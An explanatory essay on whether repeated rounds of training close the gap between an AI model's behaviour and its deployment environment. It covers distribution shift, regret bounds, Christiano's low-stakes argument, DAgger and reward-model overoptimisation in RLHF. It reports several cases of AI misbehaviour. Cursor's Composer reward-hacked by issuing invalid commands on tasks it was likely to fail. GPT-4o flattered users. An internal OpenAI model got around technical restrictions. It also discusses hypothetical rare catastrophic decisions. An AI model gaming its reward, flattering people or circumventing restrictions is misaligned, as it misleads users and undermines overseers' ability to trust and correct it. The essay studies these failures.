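# How well iterated training corrects the mismatch between an AI system and its deployment environment

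## What is the mismatch, and what does another round of training do about it?

A machine learning model gets its behaviour in one set of conditions and does its work in another. Developers train it on stored text, labelled examples or simulated tasks, and then release it into a deployment environment: the users, tools, tasks and consequences that it meets in real use. Some of what it tends to do will suit that environment badly. The mismatch is how much worse the model does there than the best available model would, judged by the intended objective, which is whatever the developers want the model to achieve in deployment. (Biologists use the word in a related sense, for traits that evolved in one habitat and do harm in another.)

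Developers respond with iterated training, in which they repeatedly deploy or sample a model, collect feedback and update the model. The optimistic view is that enough rounds will gradually remove the mismatch. The mathematical version of this view relies on a bound on regret, which is the total extra loss from using the sequence of deployed models instead of a chosen comparison model. Judging this view requires some understanding of what an update does to a model and where the feedback comes from.

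### Gradient descent and dispositions

The models behind chatbots and coding assistants are neural networks, very large formulas whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. To train one, developers choose a loss, a number that rises as the output gets worse. An algorithm then computes, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. This is gradient descent. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016), a long review, gives the step for the version that looks at one random example at a time:

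new w = w − α∇f(w)

Here w stands for the weights, ∇f(w) for the slope of the loss on that example, and α for the step size. Take a model with a single weight x and a loss of (x − 9)². At x = 8 the slope is −2, so a step of size 0.1 moves x to 8.2 and the loss falls from 1 to 0.64. With enough further steps, x gets as close to 9 as the developers want. With billions of weights the loss function is more complicated, and descent may end in a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves even though a better solution exists farther away.

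Developers want a model to have low loss on every input it will receive in deployment. They do not have that data, so they minimise the average loss on the examples they have. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* quotes an inequality that bounds the gap between the measured error rate and the true one. For a model fixed in advance and tested on 10,000 independent examples, the gap is at most about 1.4 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The guarantee is weaker for a model trained on those same examples, and it does not hold when the deployment inputs come from a different distribution.

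Training gives a model dispositions, or tendencies to behave in certain ways in given kinds of situations. The model has these even for situations that haven't occurred yet, because its weights already determine how it would answer a request nobody has sent. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars on images from a game engine. The detector did well on other images from the engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture and the detector had learned to recognize that texture. The detector already had the disposition to fail on real roads when it passed its tests. When a model acts as well as predicts, researchers call it a policy, a rule that maps situations to actions or answers.

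### How deployment differs from training

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it is now used in. For a model that predicts a label Y from inputs X, *Shift Happens* (2021) defines it as any change in their joint probabilities, P_old(X, Y) ≠ P_new(X, Y), which covers several quite different problems.

One kind of mismatch is covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right answer to each stays the same, as when a classifier trained only on photographs of cats and dogs is given cartoons. If old and new inputs overlap, developers can correct for this without new labels by giving more weight to the old examples that resemble the new ones. The correction fails for inputs that had no chance of appearing in training, such as cartoons in a set of photographs, because the required weight is infinite. A related kind is label shift, in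 which the mix of answers changes (a disease becomes more common, say) but each answer still goes with the same sort of input.

Under concept shift, the right answer for a given input changes. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives as examples the criteria for diagnosing mental illness and the names Americans in different regions use for soft drinks. In the extreme case, every label flips while the inputs stay the same, so the shift can't be detected from the inputs alone and someone has to supply new answers. In deployed systems, the change often comes from the people in charge. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) lists shifting priorities, new regulations and updated safety constraints among the reasons a model's goals change after release.

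Deployment also has consequences that training lacked, since failing a simulated task harms nobody. Simulations are incomplete as well. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its coding agent Composer in simulated programming environments, and *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. The gap between simulation and real use can matter for safety. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work unattended for very long periods, that sometimes got around technical restrictions during limited use by staff. Earlier models had stopped at such barriers and gone back to the user. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured the behaviour, and the company concluded that test conditions "will never perfectly match"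 real use.

A model can also cause the shift. If a lender's model favours applicants in Oxford shoes, applicants will start wearing them, and the next batch of data will reflect this. Retraining may then settle at a stable point, where the model is already the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged.

### One round of training

In each cycle of Composer's training loop, Cursor serves the current version of the model, called a checkpoint, to customers, and software in the editor records how they respond. One cycle gathers billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

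Developers then have to turn the records into a score. Cursor's simpler product, a code-completion model called Tab, provides an example. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain suppose that Tab should show a suggestion only when the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. They give an accepted suggestion 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and silence 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion scores 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average. This is positive when p is above 0.25 and negative when p is below it, so a policy that maximizes the average score shows suggestions above that threshold and stays silent below it. (Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion, among other things.) When no user action clearly signals acceptance or rejection, developers can ask people to compare outputs and fit a second model, called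 a reward model, to predict which outputs people prefer. Training a policy against the reward model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Whatever its source, the score is the measured objective, which training optimises, and it can differ from the intended objective. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid tool command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts then didn't count against it. This is an example of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend. To remedy this, Cursor began counting invalid commands as failures.

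The algorithm then updates the model, making high-scoring actions more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Its estimate of the right direction is sound only for on-policy data, which is data produced by the version of the model being updated. After one update, the existing data comes from the previous version, so Cursor has to release the new Tab model to find out how it behaves. Jackson and colleagues add that, for Composer, stale data would also raise the risk of overoptimisation, which is training past the point where a higher measured score still means a better result by the intended objective.

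Before releasing a new checkpoint, Cursor tests it for significant regressions. If there are none, the checkpoint goes live and the next cycle begins. The whole process takes about five hours, which accounts for most of the latency, the delay between a model's action and the moment an update based on it is in use. Cursor reports that in a controlled comparison on live users, an improved Composer 1.5 made edits that stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often and drew 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Both are the kind of signal the training rewards, so they are better evidence that the loop raises its measured objective than that programmers are better off.

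ChatGPT's rounds are slower. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), GPT-4o had received five major updates in about a year. The update that finished rolling out on 25 April 2025 added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses. OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause this, and that the clicks probably made it worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Its automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model beforehand seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and began withdrawing it three days later. The testing step relied partly on the same sort of user approval as the scoring step, so it was poorly suited to catching errors in that approval.

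A round of training can also include improving the tests. After the incidents with its long-running model, OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the failures. It then trained the model further, partly to remember instructions over long tasks, and restored limited access. It reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to training, because OpenAI also added a monitor that can halt a session midway without changing the model's dispositions.

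### How much of the old model each round keeps

Retraining from scratch discards the old weights and trains a new model, usually on old and new data together. This takes the most compute, and *Environment and Distribution Shift* reserves it for abrupt changes in the task. When the change is gradual, the textbook recommends continued fine-tuning, which keeps the weights and takes a few more training steps on new data. Fine-tuning takes far less compute, but it preserves any disposition the new data don't affect, including bad ones. It also relies on plasticity, a network's ability to keep learning from further training. ChatGPT's updates, as OpenAI described them in 2025, fall in between, since each involved new post-training (the later stages that shape a model's conduct) on a base model trained beforehand.

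Repeated RLHF updates both the reward model and the policy. As the policy changes, its outputs drift away from the ones people compared, so developers collect new comparisons and refit the reward model before training the policy again.

In continuous learning from live use, developers continually release and update a model. Cursor's Tab model handles over 400 million requests a day, and each round of release and data collection takes 1.5 to 2 hours, whereas Cursor says most providers release a new model every few months. The resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Behdin and colleagues want continuous learning to become the norm. They call the usual practice "train-then-fix" and argue that it only postpones the problem, because the world is too complicated for any finite training phase to cover. Their claim applies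 only if a reward signal is still available after release, and it has exceptions, such as a checkers program that has provably solved the game and has nothing left to learn.

This condition is hard to meet for general-purpose language models. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that the company training a model usually cannot access the environments where its customers run it, and that those environments usually return text, such as an error message, rather than a numerical score. The paper proposes extracting lessons from this text, training them into the model, and redeploying it to gather more. *CLaaS* (2026) proposes a service that collects records of live use through an ordinary chat interface and updates the model in the background. The condition is easier to meet for Tab than in either of these cases, because a keystroke shows whether the user welcomed a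 suggestion.

### Three parts of the mismatch

Let J(m) be the loss of a model m in today's deployment environment by the intended objective, so that lower is better. Write m for the model now in use and m* for the best one available, meaning the setting of the same network's weights with the lowest J. The mismatch is J(m) − J(m*). Two further models help to take it apart: f_old, the best fit to the feedback that developers have collected, and f_now, the best fit to the feedback that today's environment would give. Then

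J(m) − J(m*) = [J(m) − J(f_old)] + [J(f_old) − J(f_now)] + [J(f_now) − J(m*)]

The equation always holds, because the middle quantities cancel.

The first bracket is optimisation error, which arises when training has stopped short of the best fit or settled in a local optimum. The second is lag, which in general is the distance between a model's current behaviour and what the changed environment now calls for, though this bracket measures only the part caused by old feedback. The last is objective error, which remains even when the model fits today's feedback perfectly, because that feedback favours the wrong behaviour. GPT-4o's flattery was largely objective error.

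Splitting a loss this way is an old idea. Learning theorists had long separated the error due to a limited family of models from the error due to limited data, and *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (Bottou and Bousquet, 2008) added the error due to imperfect optimisation. *Stochastic, Distributed and Federated Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) calls these approximation, estimation and optimisation error. This scheme assumes that the data come from the right source and that training rewards the right thing. Neither assumption is safe in iterated training, which is why the split used here also includes terms for lag and objective error.

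Suppose the model again has one weight, x, and J = (x − 10)². Training on the old feedback was moving x toward 9 and stopped at 8. Training on today's feedback would move it toward 12.

| Model | x | Intended loss J |
|---|---|---|
| In use (m) | 8 | 4 |
| Best fit to the feedback collected (f_old) | 9 | 1 |
| Best fit to today's feedback (f_now) | 12 | 4 |
| Best available (m*) | 10 | 0 |

Optimisation error is 4 − 1 = 3, lag is 1 − 4 = −3, and objective error is 4 − 0 = 4, for a total of 4. Lag is negative because fitting the old feedback happens to bring x closer to the right answer than fitting the new feedback does. If the developers finish the old training run, x reaches 9 and the loss drops to 1. If they then switch to current feedback and fit it perfectly, x reaches 12 and the loss returns to 4, so eliminating the first two errors has not reduced the loss overall.

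Their own measurements would show steady improvement. If the measured loss today is (x − 12)², it falls from 16 to 9 to 0 over the same moves. Training straight from 8 towards 12 would pass through the ideal value of 10, but the measured loss would still be falling there, so they would see no reason to stop.

These numbers were chosen to make the point, and less extreme ones give a less extreme result. If today's feedback had favoured 10.5, fitting it perfectly would have cut the loss from 4 to 0.25. In this example, a perfect fit helps whenever the feedback's optimum is closer to 10 than the current model is. Fitting the feedback better may therefore often reduce the mismatch, but it is not guaranteed to. The remaining questions are about when each of the three terms shrinks.

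## Why might repeated retraining be enough?

The most careful argument that retraining can be enough comes from Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment, the problem of building systems that try to do what people want. He made it in 2021 for what he calls low-stakes settings, where no small group of decisions matters much and people care only about average behaviour over a long period. A model in such a setting will sometimes handle inputs badly because they are unlike its training data, but it adapts once its developers record those cases and train on them. In an interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, Christiano said that a system "can do bad things for a while as it moves out of distribution", but that its developers eventually include those cases in training.

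Suppose a popular programming library changes its commands. A coding assistant trained before the change keeps suggesting the old ones, and each bad suggestion wastes a minute of a programmer's time. Programmers correct the suggestions, the assistant's developers retrain it on the corrections, and after some rounds it uses the new commands. The only harm from this distribution shift is the time programmers lost in the meantime.

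### What Christiano assumes

Low stakes is a condition on the world the model works in. It requires that AI systems, taken together, be unable to seize resources quickly or corrupt their own training, because otherwise nobody could retrain them in time. Christiano told Filan that he prefers assumptions about the world to assumptions about the algorithm, because researchers who assume that some part of an algorithm will work tend to push most of the difficulty into that part.

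Developers must also keep getting new data from the situations the model now encounters, and they must be able to train on it quickly relative to the period they care about. They then don't have to foresee the difficult cases, because they can train on the ones that occur.

Christiano also assumes that the objective is right, so that the feedback rewards what the developers actually want. He doesn't claim that anyone has such an objective. He studies the low-stakes case because it sets aside sudden disasters and leaves finding a good objective as the main problem.

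Finally, training must find the aligned model about as easily as an equally capable misaligned one. In the three-part split, this condition keeps optimisation error small, and a correct objective removes objective error. Fresh data keeps the lag from lasting long, and low stakes limit the harm done in the meantime.

### The size of the shortfall

In the formal version, a model makes T decisions in a row. Let ρ be the most that one decision can change the total value of the outcome. Let k be the latency, counted in decisions, so that developers can train on everything up to decision t before the model makes decision t + k. Christiano's target is a total shortfall, compared with an aligned model, of at most some fixed constant times ρk√T. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula, on the condition that the training objective is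 perfect.

With the constant set to 1, ρ = 1 and k = 10, the formula gives:

| Decisions (T) | Total shortfall, at most | Per decision, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 |

The total keeps growing, but more slowly than the number of decisions, so the average shrinks towards zero. The bound is useful only if ρk is small compared with the total at stake. If one decision could lose 1,000 instead of 1, the limit at a million decisions would be 10 per decision, which is too high to be useful when an ordinary decision is worth about 1. A busy service also has a large k. Cursor's Tab model, for example, makes at least 25 million decisions between updates.

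### Why the costs of single decisions add up

Part of the argument follows from definitions alone. Let U_t(y) be the expected value of the outcome if the model outputs y at decision t and an aligned model makes every later decision. Let y_t be the model's actual output, and y\*_t the output the aligned model would give at the same point.

Then U_1(y\*_1) is the value of having the aligned model throughout, and U_T(y_T) is the value the actual model achieves. In between, U_t(y_t) equals U_{t+1}(y\*_{t+1}), because both describe the same history: the actual model makes the first t decisions and the aligned model makes the rest. It follows that

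U_1(y\*_1) − U_T(y_T) = Σ [U_t(y\*_t) − U_t(y_t)], summed over t = 1, …, T

The sum telescopes, meaning that the second term of each bracket cancels the first term of the next. If the aligned model would have produced an outcome worth 100, and three decisions by the actual model take the expected value to 97, 97 and 96, the shortfall is 3 + 0 + 1 = 4.

Each bracket counts all the consequences of one decision, including those that arrive years later, assuming that an aligned model handles everything afterwards. This turns one long problem into T short ones, each with a loss of at most ρ. However, the feedback would have to measure U_t, which Christiano grants nobody can compute, since the best decision may depend on facts that come out only years later. He settles for a model that does as well as the aligned one in expectation, given what people know at the time.

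### What an online regret bound is

To limit the sum of these one-step losses, Christiano turns to the theory of online learning, in which a learner keeps acting while it learns. Hazan (2019), in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, describes it as a repeated game. In round t the learner chooses its weights w_t, then sees a loss function f_t and suffers the loss f_t(w_t). Its regret after T rounds is

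Σ f_t(w_t) − min_w Σ f_t(w)

The second term is the total loss of the best single setting of the weights, chosen with hindsight. Because this comparison model stays fixed, the regret is also called static regret. (Comparison with a model that changes over time is harder.) An online regret bound is an upper limit on the regret that holds for every permitted sequence of losses.

A regret bound can survive distribution shift because the losses need not come from a stable source. An adversary may even choose them in response to what the learner does. *Online guarantees and AI control*, an essay about what safety arguments can assume of a learning system, contrasts this online guarantee with a batch guarantee, which covers only new inputs from the same distribution as the training data. But an online guarantee is still relative, so if every available setting of the weights does badly after a shift,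 a learner can have low regret and also do badly.

Hazan also requires bounded losses, because otherwise an adversary could make the first loss so much larger than the later ones that the learner would never recover. In Christiano's version, ρ provides this bound.

The √T comes from a short calculation, shown here for a model with one weight. Let w\* be the comparison model and g_t the slope of the loss at w_t. A gradient step of size α changes the squared distance to w\* as follows:

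(w_{t+1} − w\*)² = (w_t − w\*)² − 2αg_t(w_t − w\*) + α²g_t²

Solve this for g_t(w_t − w\*) and add up the rounds. The distances telescope, leaving

Σ g_t(w_t − w\*) ≤ D²/(2α) + αG²T/2

where D is the starting distance from w\* and G the steepest slope. Small steps make the first term large, because the learner takes a long time to reach w\*. Large steps make the second term large, because the learner overreacts to each round. The best compromise is α = D/(G√T), which brings the total to DG√T.

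We need convexity to turn this limit on slopes times distances into a limit on regret. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so its curve never falls below any of its tangent lines. The extra loss f_t(w_t) − f_t(w\*) is therefore at most g_t(w_t − w\*), and the regret is at most DG√T.

This last step fails without convexity. For example, a loss that is the same in every round might have two valleys, with the learner at the bottom of one and w\* at the bottom of the other, which is deeper by 1. The slope at w_t is zero, so the learner never moves and loses an extra 1 every round. Its regret after T rounds is T, so its average regret stays at 1.

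Regret also depends on how much trainers learn from each piece of feedback. According to *Online guarantees and AI control*, regret typically grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate models when trainers can score every candidate on every example. When they learn about a candidate only by trying it, regret grows in proportion to the number of candidates. With 1,000 candidates, these factors are roughly 7 and 1,000. A chatbot's users rate only the reply they saw, which is closer to the second case.

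### Does the argument carry over to neural networks?

The calculation does not cover neural networks, because their loss functions are not convex. Christiano acknowledges this but argues that when gradient descent fails to find the best solution, aligned and unaligned models are both worse for it. He would compare the deployed model with the best *learnable* one, and he thinks a √T bound on that comparison is plausible, though he has only a heuristic argument for it. He adds that any satisfactory alignment method must already explain why the aligned model is not much harder to find. The experiments he knew of in 2021 were broadly consistent with this view, and he said he would revise it if other experiments were not.

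Theory offers some support for the idea that repeated retraining is enough. Suggala and Netrapalli (2019) prove in *Online Non-Convex Learning* that no deterministic algorithm can drive average regret to zero on general non-convex losses, but that a randomised one can if it has an optimisation oracle, a procedure that finds a near-minimum of any loss it is given. In each round, the algorithm adds a random linear term to the sum of all past losses and has the oracle minimise the result. Average regret then falls in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, as it does for convex losses. They consider the oracle a reasonable assumption because, in practice, gradient descent seems to find nearly optimal solutions for deep networks fairly quickly.

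The bound still includes the oracle's error, though. If the oracle misses the minimum by 0.05 each time, a term of order 0.05 per round remains, however many rounds follow. The theorem thus replaces convexity with the assumption that training nearly finds the best model, which is the point in dispute. Because the oracle works on all past losses at once, the procedure is more like retraining from scratch on the full record than fine-tuning the latest model.

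Christiano's reply works best against the worry that a developer who insists on an aligned model will fall behind one who doesn't. If the difficulty of training handicaps both equally, neither gains an advantage. But the mismatch is the gap between the deployed model and the best available one, whether or not training can reach that model. Suppose the best available model has an intended loss of 0, the best learnable model has 3, and the deployed model averages 3.1. Regret against the best learnable model is then 0.1 per decision, while the mismatch is 3.1. Further rounds of training can eliminate that regret and still leave a mismatch of 3.

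The claim that the limits of training affect both models alike also needs evidence. Gradient descent may find a shortcut more easily than the intended behaviour, as it did when the roadside detector learned the texture of a game engine's roadsides. The limits of training would then degrade the intended model more than its rival. Christiano's assumption about ease of training excludes such cases, but it is a requirement for a future alignment method, not evidence that existing methods meet it. Buhl and colleagues, who build on his argument, write that they have no good evidence against the possibility that gradient descent settles in a local minimum and never reaches the intended solution.

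### DAgger, a case with a proof

A firmer result comes from imitation learning, in which developers train a policy to copy an expert, such as a human driver. They usually record the expert at work and train the policy to take the same action in each recorded state (the situation at one step). If the policy later makes a mistake, it can reach a state the expert never visited. It has no training for that state, so it is likely to make another mistake.

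Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the policy's total cost can exceed the expert's by up to εT². Here T is the number of steps in one run of the task, each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and ε is the policy's error rate on the states the expert visits. The gap can be this large because the policy has T chances to go wrong and each error can raise the cost of up to T steps.

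Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), changes where the data come from:

1. Record the expert and train a first policy on the recording.
2. Let that policy run, and note the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy on the whole set, and return to step 2.

The extra cost is then at most uTε plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate of the best single policy on the states collected across the rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately after.

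For ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the first limit is 0.01 × 100² = 100, which means failure at every step. With u = 1, the second is 0.01 × 100 = 1, ignoring the constant. The first limit is somewhat pessimistic for these values because the first mistake often comes late or not at all. If one mistake ruins that step and all later ones, the expected number of failed steps is about 37, which is still far more than 1.

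The proof uses the same kind of telescoping sum as Christiano's argument, with the policy acting for the first t steps and the expert for the rest. The quantity u plays the same role as ρ. It is small if the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, but if a mistake is permanent, u can be as large as T, and the limit goes back to εT². The proof also needs a strongly convex loss (one that curves upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount), a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, and an expert who can label every state the learner reaches. The two values of ε may differ, since the right action can be harder to learn in the unusual states that a learner's own actions lead to.

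Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, using a linear controller that steered from a small image of the screen. A policy trained only on a human's laps did not improve with more data, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed how to recover from an error. DAgger added one lap per round, and by the end of 15 rounds it had produced a policy that never fell off the track. In a version of *Super Mario Bros.*, a policy trained on an expert program's play kept getting stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. Policies trained on the states they reached in their own play eventually learned to get free.

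The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, where DAgger raised the share of characters read correctly from 83.6% to 85.5%. An error there affects later inputs only through the previously predicted letter. Collecting data on the learner's own states seems to matter most when mistakes lead to new situations, as they do for an agent working through a long task. The racing game also met the low-stakes condition, because it put karts that fell off back in the middle of the track.

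### A good average can hide a disaster

A regret bound limits the total loss but not how it is distributed over time. In the example with 10,000 decisions, a limit of 1,000 permits 1,000 of the worst possible decisions in a row. Even a model that had lost only 200 over the first 9,000 decisions could make 800 of the worst possible decisions in the last 1,000 and stay within the limit.

*Online guarantees and AI control* describes an extreme case in which a predictor does as well as a human on average but gets every important question wrong. This can happen if the predictor also predicts some trivial detail that looks random to people, and does so often enough that each completely wrong answer is offset by a success on the detail. The essay calls this behaviour very unnatural. It suggests requiring the predictor to do as well as a team made up of itself and a person, which could rely on human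 judgement for important decisions, but describes this remedy as unsatisfying.

Average performance is the wrong measure when harm is irreversible. Christiano described to Filan a system that works well except that, once in every quadrillion decisions, it decides to start killing everyone. A sample of a billion decisions would have about a one-in-a-million chance of containing such a case, so developers would almost certainly have no example to train on. Once the case occurred, retraining could not undo the harm. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) proposes giving systems in high-stakes work a supervisor they can ask for help, like the human driver who can take over a robotic vehicle. The system then doesn't have to learn about disasters by trial and error, but it must ask for help before it acts.

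Another approach is to change the setting so that the stakes are low. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular use) for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a research paper, then the company resets the data centre. Training continues, to keep the agent's error rate from drifting upward. The company must separately show that the remaining errors could not add up to an unacceptable outcome, even if each were as harmful as possible.

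Because the paper itself leaves the sandbox, they propose a stricter test for it. The company uses the paper only if it passes every one of several debates between AI systems about whether it is sound. They accept that relying on continued training fails where a few errors can cause great harm, and they do not think their sketch can yet support a strong argument that a system is aligned.

Harm can also build up slowly. Christiano himself points out that a world in which every large change takes thousands of small steps would still be in danger if people couldn't understand what AI systems were doing at each step. He told Filan that his default picture of failure is a world that will "gradually drift off the rails". He compared humanity to someone who is rich on paper but whose instructions never lead to anything, and who can't work out whom to hold responsible.

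In such a world each decision may be low-stakes and training may work as intended, but the feedback fails because the people providing it do not notice the small harms. If each decision does 0.05 of damage that nobody records, a million decisions do 50,000, which is five times the limit in the table. Unrecorded damage grows in proportion to T, so it eventually exceeds any bound that grows with √T.

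## Does repeated feedback correct errors in the feedback itself?

Christiano's argument depends on the feedback rewarding what developers want. In RLHF, that feedback passes through a reward model, which may mispredict which answer people would prefer. People may also prefer an answer that the developers would not want. Collecting more comparisons can fix mispredictions, since each one records what people chose. But the new comparisons will also reflect any preferences that the developers don't want, so collecting more of them can't correct those preferences.

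### Why a reward model fails as the policy changes

Developers usually fit the first reward model to comparisons between answers that the starting policy wrote. The reward model gives every answer a score R, and training adjusts it until the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

fits the recorded choices as well as possible. An answer that scores 1 point more than its rival should then win about 73% of comparisons, and one that scores 2 points more should win about 88%.

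Suppose that answers differ only in length, and that people value an answer of y paragraphs at 4y − y² points, so they like two paragraphs best. Suppose also that the reward model can only award a fixed number of points, w, for each paragraph. The starting policy writes one-paragraph answers. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose people rate these answers directly instead of comparing them. They give each one 3 points, so the best fit is w = 3.

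| Paragraphs | Value to people | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 0 | 12 |

The reward model scores the one-paragraph answers in its training data correctly but overrates all longer ones, so a policy trained against it writes longer and longer answers. When they reach four paragraphs, the measured score has risen from 3 to 12, but people find the answers worthless. More ratings of one-paragraph answers would not help, because w = 3 already fits them perfectly.

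Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) point out in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that once the policy has changed, a reward model fitted to the original policy's answers is generally no longer the best one available, even with unlimited data. They describe this as covariate shift combined with a reward model that cannot represent human preferences exactly.

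Optimisation also tends to select whatever the reward model overrates. If 100 equally good answers have scores that differ only through random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the top-scoring answer will be overrated by about 2.5 points on average, even though it is no better than the others.

Developers limit the damage by penalising the policy for its KL divergence, a measure of how far it has moved from its starting point. To compute it, they sample answers from the current policy and average the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. The penalty keeps the policy near answers that resemble the reward model's training data, but it also limits how much the policy can improve.

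Some remedies need no new labels. Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to those whose answers the current policy is likely to write. They tested this on a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter policy, using a larger reward model as the judge. Ordinary RLHF beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time, and their method beat them 73.6% of the time. Reweighting may explain only part of the gain, because they also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a test with a single random seed, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. To keep the estimates stable, they had also flattened the weights so heavily that a pair of answers a million times more likely under the current policy counted barely more than any other.

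Another remedy is to train several reward models and trust an answer less when their scores differ. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons, each from a different random start. They scored each answer by the lowest of the five scores, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement. To imitate human annotators, who typically agree only 60–75% of the time, they mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons. Both scoring rules stopped overoptimisation when they used the reward models only to pick the best of many answers, but they also needed a small KL penalty when they trained a policy against the models. Because all five models learn from the same labels, they can share an error. In the length example, all five would learn w = 3 and give four paragraphs a high score.

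New preferences add information that the old data lack. If people rate some three-paragraph answers, the reward model can learn that these are worth 3, not 9. Each cycle should therefore make the reward model accurate on the kinds of answers the policy now gives.

### Four rounds of new preferences

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how well repeated feedback works over four rounds. Their policy was a language model with 410 million parameters, and their proxy reward models had 70 million or 160 million. A "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled the comparisons in place of people. Its scores counted as the truth, so they could measure the proxies' errors exactly.

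In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better answer in each pair. Wolf and colleagues then trained a new proxy on these choices and a policy against that proxy. They tested both on 2,000 unseen instructions during training, and ran most versions of the experiment with eight random seeds.

The repair largely worked. Over the rounds, the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed, and the policy achieved a higher gold score for a given KL divergence. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once KL divergence passed about 200. Spread evenly over a 256-token answer, a divergence of 200 makes each token about 2.2 times as likely as it was before training. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model each time kept a positive gold score even at that divergence.

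The gains flattened after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth regardless of the design. Average scores also understated the problem. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, the two diverged again in every round once the policy had moved far enough, though they diverged fastest in the first.

Pooling the preference data from all rounds worked better than using only the latest batch or an equal-sized sample from every batch. This is partly because the pooled set was larger, with 4,000 comparisons by round four while the others had 1,000. But quantity can't fully explain the improvement over rounds, because the version that used only the latest batch did much better in round four than in round one without having more labels. It therefore also matters which policy's answers the labels describe.

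The choice of starting policy mattered even more. Restarting each round from the original policy worked most reliably. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the last policy, training overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover, and the average gold score was no higher than zero in rounds three and four. They also tried starting each round partway between the previous round's starting point and its final policy. Results then improved steadily, especially with the larger reward model, but runs that had overoptimised badly did not recover.

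A better reward model therefore doesn't automatically undo what a worse one taught the policy. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy: after long training, the policy's answers vary very little. Reinforcement learning makes the better of a policy's own answers more likely, so when the answers are nearly all the same, there are few better ones to reinforce. Restarting avoids this, but it discards what the policy had learned and limits how much it can improve in one round.

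These models are small, and four rounds is few compared with a product that updates several times a day. The gold model's judgments are also more consistent than those of a crowd of people, who can tire and disagree with one another.

### Alignment collapse

Repeated feedback may fail to correct errors even when the judge is perfect. In the length example, suppose people rate the policy's latest answers in every round. When the answers have y paragraphs, the refitted reward model awards w = (4y − y²)/y = 4 − y points per paragraph. At two paragraphs, the best length, w is 2 and the answer correctly scores 4. But w is still positive, so training keeps making answers longer. At three paragraphs w is 1, and training stops lengthening answers only at four, where both w and the value to people are 0. The reward model scores the current answers correctly in every round, but between two and four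 paragraphs it wrongly rewards making them longer.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, trace this kind of failure to a missing term in the policy's update. Standard RLHF treats the reward model as fixed while the policy trains. But the policy's answers become the next reward model's training data, so a change in the policy also changes how the next reward model will score it. The full slope is

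slope with the reward model held fixed + (effect of its weights on the score) × (effect of the policy on its weights)

In the example, the first part is 4 − y, where y is the number of paragraphs. The second part is −y, because raising w, the points per paragraph, by 1 would raise the score by y, and each added paragraph lowers w by 1. The total is 4 − 2y, which is zero at two paragraphs, the length people like best. Standard training leaves out the second part, so it continues to four paragraphs, where 4 − y is zero.

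Gauthier and colleagues use the term "alignment collapse" for what happens when the policy exploits the reward model's errors and retraining on the resulting answers fails to remove those errors or makes them worse. They explain informally that even when retraining corrects the score for one overrated kind of answer, the policy may already have moved to another kind that the reward model scores unreliably.

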